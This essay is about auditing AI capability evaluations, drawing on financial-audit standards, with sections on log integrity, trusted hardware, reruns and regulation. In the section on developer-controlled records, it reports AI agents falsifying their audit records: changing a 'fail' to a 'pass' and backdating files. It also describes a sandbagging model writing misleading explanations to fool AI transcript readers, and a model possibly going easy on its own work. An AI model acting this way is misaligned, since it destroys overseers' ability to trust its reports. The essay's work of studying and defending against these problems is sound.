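The PCAOB lists existence and completeness among the claims a company implicitly makes about its accounts. Existence means that what the company reports is real, and completeness means that it has left nothing out. Tracing the 38% backwards tests existence. To test completeness, the auditor has to start from a record outside the evaluation file and check that everything in that record also appears in the file.

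Suppose the system that schedules jobs on the developer's computers shows nine launches of the hacking evaluation in March, but the file mentions only one. The auditor asks about each launch:

- Three crashed within minutes.
- Two were trial runs on five tasks.
- One used the wrong checkpoint.
- An engineer cancelled one after 40 tasks.
- Two ran to the end and scored 38% and 51%.

The developer may have had a good reason to discard the 51% score, such as a scorer that accepted wrong answers. In that case, somebody should have written the reason down at the time, and the auditor should be able to see the fault in the transcripts. The cancelled run also needs an explanation, because a developer could stop any run that is heading for a high score.

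Token use provides a second check. The reported run had 500 attempts with a limit of two million tokens each, so it can't have used more than one billion. If the evaluation team's account shows four billion for the same period, counted in the same way, the unexplained tokens are enough for three more full runs.

These checks work best with records that the evaluation team can't edit. If the developer rents its computers, the auditor can ask the cloud provider to confirm the usage directly. A bill that the developer passes on as a spreadsheet is weaker evidence, because someone could have changed it. The PCAOB has amended its rules to specify how auditors must check the reliability of outside information that a company supplies electronically.

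A developer could still hide a run under another project's name or on a separate account. Every run has to read the task files, so the auditor can check the log of who opened them for unexplained entries. This check would miss a run that used a private copy of the tasks.

### Relying on an earlier test

An auditor who has tested a pipeline thoroughly would like to avoid repeating the work for every new model. The PCAOB allows something like this for controls that run entirely by computer, because programs generally don't make careless mistakes as people do. The auditor tests the program once and, in later years, checks only that it hasn't changed. (AS 2201 calls this "benchmarking", which has nothing to do with AI benchmarks.)

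This approach requires the company to have effective controls over who can change and run its programs, and the auditor must keep testing those controls. The auditor must also consider the data a program depends on, because an unchanged program that calculates interest can still give wrong results if someone alters the table of rates. The approach works best for stable programs, particularly purchased software that the company can't modify.

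AS 2201 sets no fixed interval for repeating the full test. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) says three years is generally considered appropriate for financial systems and recommends a new test after any significant change in configuration.

Three years between full tests would be far too long for most evaluation pipelines. METR changed its tasks and evaluation software in January 2026, then corrected its analysis in March. Developers also adapt the harness to new models, and a language model used as a scorer may change without notice. The script that calculates the final percentage and a scorer that only compares two strings could reasonably go longer between full tests.

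Even if the code stays the same, a new model may behave in ways the code can't handle. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that was designed for an account with only positive amounts and stops working when negative amounts appear. Similarly, a scorer that worked for years might fail on the first model that ends its answers with a full stop. The developer could deal with this by running the known-answer tests automatically before every evaluation and adding examples of each new model's answers. The auditor would then only have to check that the tests ran and passed, and that someone had kept them up to date.

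### What published reports leave out

Developers publish some of the information an auditor needs, but often not enough to judge the evaluation method. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. The reports cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

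Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without those results, an outsider can't tell whether any score would have led the developer to a different decision.

Details of the method can change what a score seems to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models the harder version it recommends, in which they have to pick every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Rerunning OpenAI's version would probably have shown no difference again, but someone who inspected the method might have noticed that the easier format could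 hide one.

Reed and colleagues chose reports that were more detailed than most, and the companies wrote them before STREAM existed. All three authors also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could disagree with some of their judgments. They think reports have become more detailed over time. A developer may also have records that its public report leaves out. Where details are too sensitive to publish, Reed and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent party, who can check the elicitation and vouch for it publicly, which would amount to a small pipeline inspection.

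*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. Only seven stated what access and resources the evaluators had. Three covered matters such as how the organisation chose its evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these details tended to concern the people who provided human comparison scores. No report explained what would make its results out of date, such as further training or a new tool, so an auditor who wants to rely on an old result has to work this out without the report's help.

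Staufer and colleagues scored how much the reports disclosed, not how well the evaluations were done. They also note that a report's disclosures are hard to verify, which is a reason to look at the underlying records as well.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work that Transluce, an outside group, will do at OpenAI's offices from early December 2026. Transluce will review some of the company's alignment evaluations, its safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. It can also run some of its own tests on a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce wants to know how well the alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Although these evaluations don't measure capabilities, judging them by reading old transcripts is much the same work as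 judging capability evaluations that way.

OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version of the report. The announced terms don't mention a complete list of evaluation runs, so Transluce may be able to judge the evaluations it sees but not tell whether any are missing.

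### Logs that show changes

A developer can make it much harder to alter records unnoticed by linking the entries in a log with hashes. The hash of entry i covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

If each entry in the evaluation log includes the hash of the previous entry, editing one entry changes its hash and every hash after it. The developer could recalculate them all, so it should send the latest hash to the auditor every day. The auditor can then detect any later change to the entries that hash covers. If the system also numbers each run before it starts, a deleted run leaves a gap in the numbers.

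Hashing the log protects an entry only after the developer has written it. If the entry was false from the start, or the developer never logged a run, the hashes will still match.

### Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

Special hardware can provide evidence about the run. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a trusted execution environment as an isolated part of a computer that even the operating system can't read or change. The processor measures the code inside the environment and signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider can check the signature without visiting the machine, but has to trust the manufacturer and the hardware's design.

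Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an evaluation system on this idea:

1. The auditor and the developer each check that the isolated environment is running the agreed software.
2. The auditor sends in the test code and questions, and the developer sends in the model, all in encrypted form. Neither side sees the other's material.
3. The environment runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.
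4. The statement goes into a public log. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that got the score.

The prototype worked, but only with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per parameter. It scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. It generated fewer than two tokens per second, so 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours. The cost was $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on the graphics processor, or about 48 times as much. (Schnabl and colleagues give an overhead of 21.7 times, but by their own prices this is for moving to an ordinary processor, and the isolated environment roughly doubles it again.)

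They expect a version on suitable graphics processors to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. However, they said in 2025 that the technology did not support several graphics processors working together, which frontier models need. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither of two commercial services, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, offers this protection through its interface for running models.

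A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a particular calculation produced a particular output. It can keep the model's weights secret, and it would remove the need to trust a hardware manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues say that existing zero-knowledge methods are orders of magnitude slower than their own method, which rules them out for long hacking tasks.

Both methods can prove which code ran, but not that the code was correct. If the scorer had a bug, the wrong score would still get a valid signature. Agent tasks add another problem, because the websites and target machines that a model works with may be outside the protected environment. Schnabl and colleagues also do not consider attackers who block messages, so a developer might be able to run the test several times and let only one result reach the log.

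For now, linked logs are cheap enough to use on every evaluation, while trusted hardware is mainly practical for small models and short tests.

### If the developer controls the records

Most of the evidence in an inspection comes from the developer, so a dishonest company could show the auditor false records. Under the general principles in PCAOB's *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, auditors should assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest. AS 2201 also states that managers can override controls and staff can collude to get around them.

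A single record is easy to falsify, since anyone with access to the file can change 51% to 38%. To support the false score, they would also have to change the grades, the transcripts, the token counts, the job scheduler's log and perhaps the cloud provider's bill. Different teams or companies keep these records, so more people would have to take part, and one of them might refuse or report it.

The ReproBridge project has real examples of inconsistent records. In the timing experiment mentioned earlier, the agent edited the files 8 to 17 minutes after the program finished. In another case, the scores were genuine, but a reviewer found that the agent had changed a "fail" to a "pass" in its audit records and backdated some files. These forgeries were clumsy, and careful ones might have gone unnoticed, so the cases don't show how often an inspection would catch a determined developer.

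A developer could also run the whole evaluation on a weaker checkpoint and label it as the stronger one. All the records would then be consistent without any editing. To catch this, the auditor would have to test whether the named checkpoint would plausibly have written those transcripts.

An auditor inspecting a pipeline relies on records the developer supplies, but a rerun has the same weakness because the developer also supplies the checkpoint. This is a good reason to prefer records from outside the evaluation team, copy logs during live runs and interview people separately. Inspection still has value, but an auditor who has seen only the evaluation team's own files should say so in the audit opinion.

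### AI agents as transcript readers

AI agents can read far more transcripts than people can, and they are already fairly good at finding faults. In ReproBridge, one agent looked for violations, a second tried to refute each one, and a panel handled cases still in dispute. To test this, two people checked 818 results from eight randomly chosen papers, including results that no agent had flagged. They agreed that 39 were invalid. A system using OpenAI's Codex found 31 of these, and one using Claude found 24. Each wrongly rejected four of the 779 valid results.

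An auditor can therefore take a flag from such a system seriously, but can't treat the absence of flags as proof that the grades are correct. If 40 of the 500 hacking grades were wrong, agents that caught 80% of them would miss eight. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the agents did not flag. If they read 60 and find no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the rest are wrong. More than 20 grades could still be wrong, which could change the score by over four points.

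The choice of reader may also matter. When Claude Opus 5 reran experiments from the original code, Codex rejected 43 of its 961 matching results, while the Claude system, which also used Opus 5, rejected none. Of Gemini's results, the Claude system rejected 119 and Codex rejected 173. Opus 5 may have been lenient towards its own work, or its violations may have been harder to spot. Wang and colleagues did not set out to test which. Until someone does, an auditor should avoid using a model to check its own transcripts, and preferably use readers from at least two developers.

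Text in a transcript can also influence the reader. A model that hides what it can do might write a convincing explanation for giving up, and an AI reader might accept it. The auditor can test for this by mixing transcripts with known faults and misleading explanations in with the real ones, then counting how many of the planted ones the reader catches.

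## When inspection has to replace the rerun

An auditor can't rerun every evaluation. The developer may have deleted the checkpoint, for example, or the test may need 150 new volunteers. Financial auditors have a similar difficulty with estimates, such as how much customer debt a company will never collect. They can't check such an estimate by recounting, because it depends partly on judgments about the future.

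### Three ways to audit an estimate

Under PCAOB's *AS 2501*, the auditor of an estimate can use any of three approaches, alone or together:

1. Test the process that the company used to produce the estimate.
2. Develop an independent expectation, which is the auditor's own estimate, and compare the two.
3. Look at evidence from later events, such as whether the customers paid.

An auditor can therefore accept an estimate without producing their own. For a capability evaluation, the first approach corresponds to inspecting the pipeline, the second to testing the model independently, and the third to observing what people manage to do with the model after its release.

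Testing the process means evaluating the company's methods, data and significant assumptions. According to the PCAOB, an assumption is ordinarily significant if small changes to it can change the estimate a lot, or if it is open to manipulation or bias, involves unobservable data, or depends on the company's intentions. The hacking evaluation has assumptions of all four kinds. The score may be sensitive to the token limit, and the developer could choose a counting rule that suits it. Nobody can observe how much a future attacker will spend. The conclusion may also rely on the developer's promise to retest the model after adding tools.

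If the company has found that different methods give significantly different estimates, the auditor has to learn why it chose its method and decide whether that choice was appropriate. This would apply to a developer that could have reported either 38% or 61% from the same transcripts.

The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), a staff publication, lists common faults in audits of smaller companies. One is testing significant assumptions only by asking questions or redoing the arithmetic. An AI auditor would make the same mistake by only asking the engineers whether two million tokens were enough and dividing 190 by 500.

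When developing an independent expectation, an auditor can use the company's data, assumptions or methods but must evaluate whatever they use. A rerun reuses nearly everything from the company's original evaluation, including the tasks, harness and scorer. If auditors of AI developers followed this rule, they would have to inspect those parts before relying on a matching rerun. That inspection might catch a scorer bug that every rerun reproduces.

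Later events count as evidence to the extent that they reflect conditions on the date of the estimate. Suppose a criminal uses the April model in June to break into a company in the way the policy describes. The model very probably had that ability in April. But if the criminal relied on the search tool the developer added in May, the auditor has to find out how much the tool contributed.

Auditors can eventually check an accounting estimate of what customers will pay against what they paid, but no later event can confirm a claim that a model can't do something. A year without incidents may only mean that nobody skilled has tried. The event that disproves the claim may be the attack that the evaluation was supposed to help prevent, and the developer needs an answer before release.

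The independent expectation is also weaker. An auditor who values a building can find that the company's figure is too high or too low, but an auditor's score for a model only shows that the model can do at least that well. Finally, the PCAOB tells auditors to check that the company's method follows the applicable financial reporting framework. Capability evaluations have no comparable rules, so the auditor has to rely largely on the developer's own policy.

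### Deciding whether to rerun

Before planning a rerun, the auditor can ask four questions:

1. Is the tested checkpoint available? If not, the auditor can inspect the records and test the nearest surviving checkpoint, as long as the report says which one it was.
2. Did the developer specify the procedure well enough for someone else to follow it? If not, the auditor can run a different evaluation, but a difference in scores won't show that the recorded result is wrong. The missing documentation is a finding in itself.
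3. Can the auditor afford enough attempts to answer the question? If not, it may be better to run a few and put the rest of the effort into the old transcripts.
4. Is the test safe and lawful to repeat? If not, the auditor should repeat only the harmless parts.

If all four answers are yes, a rerun is normally worth doing, along with enough inspection to check anything it reuses from the original evaluation. A single no may rule out only part of the rerun.

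The reason an auditor couldn't do necessary work affects what they can write. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* covers audits in which the auditor couldn't do everything they thought necessary. If the gap is limited, the auditor can give a qualified opinion, approving the accounts except for a stated matter. If it is too serious, the auditor gives a disclaimer, stating that they have no opinion. As under AS 2201, significant restrictions imposed by the client ordinarily lead to a disclaimer.

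A qualified opinion must use a phrase such as "except for", because the PCAOB considers "subject to" too weak. The exception must concern the possible effects on the figures, not the restriction on the auditor's work. An auditor therefore could not write "except that we could not rerun the test", which omits that the score itself might be wrong.

### Four cases

These hypothetical cases give different answers to the four questions:

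| Case | Checkpoint available? | Procedure specified? | Enough attempts affordable? | Safe and lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer benchmark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long cyber task | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if isolated |
| Human trial | Perhaps | Mostly | No | Only with new approval |
| Retired checkpoint | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**Question-and-answer benchmark.** The developer recorded 410 correct answers to 500 science questions, or 82%. The auditor checks the hash of the weights, the prompts and the answer key, then reruns the benchmark with a tolerance of 3 points. The model gets 408 right. It misses 16 questions that it got right before and correctly answers 14 that it had missed. The standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, so the 90% interval runs from 2.2 points below the recorded score to 1.4 above it, which is within the tolerance.

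The auditor could write: "Our rerun agreed with the recorded score of 82% within 3 percentage points. We did not test whether the model had seen these questions in training." The second sentence limits the scope but doesn't qualify the conclusion about the score, because the auditor had enough evidence for that conclusion.

In one long cyber task, a model has to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps. The policy's threshold is a success rate of 5%. The developer ran the task ten times, and the model failed every time, so the developer concluded that it was below the threshold. Each attempt takes three days, uses a billion tokens, and costs an illustrative $5,000.

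It would take 59 attempts without a success, at a cost of $295,000, to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 5%. The developer's ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, so its conclusion went beyond its evidence. The auditor can afford only three more attempts. If those also fail, the 13 failures will still be consistent with a success rate of up to about 21%.

Most of the useful evidence here comes from inspection. The auditor can replay a known solution to show that the network is beatable. They can also read all 13 transcripts to see whether tools crashed, whether the model was still making progress when its tokens ran out, and how far each attempt got. If no attempt passed step 8, the model is probably a long way from success, although this doesn't give a success rate.

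The auditor could write: "None of the 13 attempts we ran or examined succeeded, and none passed step 8. We could not obtain enough evidence to conclude that the success rate is below 5%." If even one of the new attempts were a verified success, the auditor would need to write a different report, because that success would show that the model can complete the attack.

When a developer relies on a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices, an auditor cannot simply rerun it. The auditor can verify the random assignment, compare the analysis with the plan registered before the trial, recalculate the statistics, and check attendance records against laboratory notebooks. A biologist who doesn't know which participants had AI help can regrade a random sample of the outcomes.

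The auditor could write: "The records support the reported completion rates, and the analysis followed the registered plan. We did not repeat the trial and do not conclude that other participants would get the same result." Inspection may be enough if the developer claims only to have reported the trial correctly. But if the developer claims that the model gives novices no meaningful help, the auditor would also have to consider whether the trial was large enough to show this. If the trial was small, the auditor may be right not to support the claim, however good the records are.

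The developer deleted the March checkpoint that scored 38% on the hacking tasks, but kept the transcripts, settings and logs. The auditor checks the score against those records and regrades the transcripts. The February and April checkpoints still exist and score 35% and 41% on the same tasks. That makes 38% plausible for March, though a skill can temporarily get worse during training.

The PCAOB considers a qualified opinion or a disclaimer appropriate when evidence about an uncertainty existed but management's record retention policies made it unavailable. In a qualified opinion, the auditor could write, "The records support the recorded score of 38%, except for any correction that a rerun of the March checkpoint might have shown to be necessary." If the developer deleted the checkpoint after the auditor asked for it to be kept, a disclaimer would be more suitable because the developer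 knowingly caused the gap.

### The worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI had to decide between a rerun and a review in 2025, before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Once the weights were public, anyone could train the model further, so tests of the released version alone could have missed what an attacker might train it to do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this training itself. OpenAI used its own reinforcement learning tools to remove the model's refusals and make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing.

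Overall, the retrained gpt-oss-120b performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" capability threshold in both areas. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach that threshold either.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains why the company asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. The training needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have, so an outside attempt would probably not have found the worst case. Safety was also a consideration. Wallace and colleagues published only high-level details of the method and did not release the retrained weights, because a full description or the weights could help an attacker.

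METR (2025) was one of the reviewers. OpenAI first gave METR an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from o4-mini, an earlier model given the same kind of training. METR could then question the researchers. OpenAI considered recommendations only if it could carry them out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent.

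Several led to changes that a faithful rerun could not have produced:

- METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. An earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed the problems and ran all the models again.
- METR wanted training data that resembled this test more closely. OpenAI added laboratory instructions into which o3 had deliberately inserted errors.
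- METR asked which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability. OpenAI published results for a version trained only to stop refusing.

ProtocolQA mattered because it was the only one of four biology evaluations in which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. Even with the extra data, the retrained gpt-oss fell short of the experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

METR could not establish what score would have put the model above the threshold. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR therefore counted this urgent recommendation as only partly addressed. Its review did not cover the model's overall capabilities, whether OpenAI should release the weights, or attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

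METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's summary. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one, though METR says its conclusions did not change. The number of adopted recommendations is also uncertain, because OpenAI's model card gives nine of 17, while the figures in METR's table add up to eight.

OpenAI's reasons for not asking outsiders to repeat the training, which was expensive and needed special tools, are convincing. Testing the retrained model was much easier, and OpenAI could have let an outsider do it through a secure interface. It did something close to this when it worked with the nonprofit SecureBio to run four of SecureBio's biology tests on the retrained model, which scored about the same as o3 on average. An auditor could have both reviewed the training method and rerun the final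 measurements.

METR's summary doesn't describe tracing the scores for gpt-oss back to individual transcripts. Its review is therefore good evidence that OpenAI improved its method, but weaker evidence that the company recorded its results accurately.

OpenAI hopes to use methodology review in other cases where outsiders can't practically run the evaluations. Such reviews have already become more common. METR's list of its own risk assessments has no reviews of a developer's methods or risk reports before October 2025, and four from then to May 2026.

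### Whether developers should have to allow reruns

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most important claims about AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to sort such claims into three tiers:

- Public: anyone can get what they need to rerun the evaluation, and the claim carries its full ordinary weight.
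- Controlled: publication would be dangerous, so a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material. The claim carries strong but qualified weight.
- Restricted: not even a confidential review is feasible. The paper can mention the result as context, but can't use it to claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

The last rule is close to the PCAOB's requirement that auditors narrow their conclusions when they lack evidence. It would also reduce the incentive for secrecy, because a developer that refused any review could not make its strongest claim.

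However, the proposal covers conference papers, but developers announce most of their release decisions in their own reports. Vishwarupe and colleagues also describe reproducibility as the standard way to find and correct distorted measurements. Reproducing a result does reveal some distortions, but a broken scorer can give the same wrong scores on every run. Controlled review seems the most useful part of the proposal because reviewers could examine the method as well as repeat the result.

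Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out four levels of assurance for audits of whole companies. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain:

| Level | Main work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, mostly running the auditor's own tests through an API | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months, including reruns of a sample of the developer's evaluations, staff interviews and reviews of decision records | $1 million or more |
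| 3, high | Several years of monitoring, with full access to all models and detailed accounts of computer use | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks designed to catch active deception, including hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

Reruns start at the second level, and the higher levels mainly add access, monitoring and inspection. This makes sense because a rerun can't reveal a hidden model or an evaluation missing from the list. An auditor at the second level can catch careless work and selective reporting, but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the sample is representative.

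Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. As of January 2026, they considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. They want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they may benefit if their proposals are adopted.

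In their example of a second-level conclusion, the auditors report that they reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations. They would have rerun only a sample, so a real report should state how many evaluations they reran and how they chose them.

Under another proposal, an independent organisation would run the original evaluations. The developer would provide a checkpoint at least a week before release, and the organisation would commit to publishing the results at launch. It could use both a standard harness and the developer's own, and publish both scores. Supporters point to Euro NCAP, a crash-testing programme that car manufacturers join voluntarily because good ratings sell cars.

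This would make models easier to compare. OpenAI has reported SWE-bench Verified scores on 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic has used all 500. It would also prevent a developer from running a test several times and publishing the score it liked best. But the independent organisation could make mistakes, so somebody would have to audit its work. A week is too short for many long tasks, and few outsiders could have done the gpt-oss training. The commercial incentive is also weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a low hacking score probably attracts fewer customers than a good crash rating.

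Any audit of whether developers keep their promises depends on what they have promised. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

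Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, and a company that combined the best commitment on each criterion would score only 54%. They took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. A company may also do more or less than it has committed to in writing. But vague wording makes an audit harder whatever the company does. If a company writes that it "may consider" pausing development, an auditor can hardly find that it broke its policy.

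### What the law requires

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers will need an audit every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

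The auditor has to check whether the developer complies with the act and assess its internal controls for compliance. This is mainly a review of the company's conduct, and an auditor could apparently complete it without rerunning any capability evaluation. But the law doesn't seem to discourage reruns. Skadden says auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and reperformance is an established test of controls. If a developer has committed to testing its models with the strongest available setup, the auditor may need a rerun to find out whether it did.

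The developer has to publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The act lets developers rely on a federal standard instead, but only if it has matching requirements for audits and risk assessments.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A developer can publish a framework without anyone having to repeat the evaluations behind it.

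Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols. Developers can show compliance by signing the EU's code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Standard protocols should make evaluations easier to repeat, but Article 55 does not require developers to have someone else repeat them.

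An auditor who expects to need reruns should arrange them by contract. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Illinois act sets rules for accessing and retaining audit results. Keeping an audit report doesn't preserve the audited model, so the contract should cover the model's checkpoint too.
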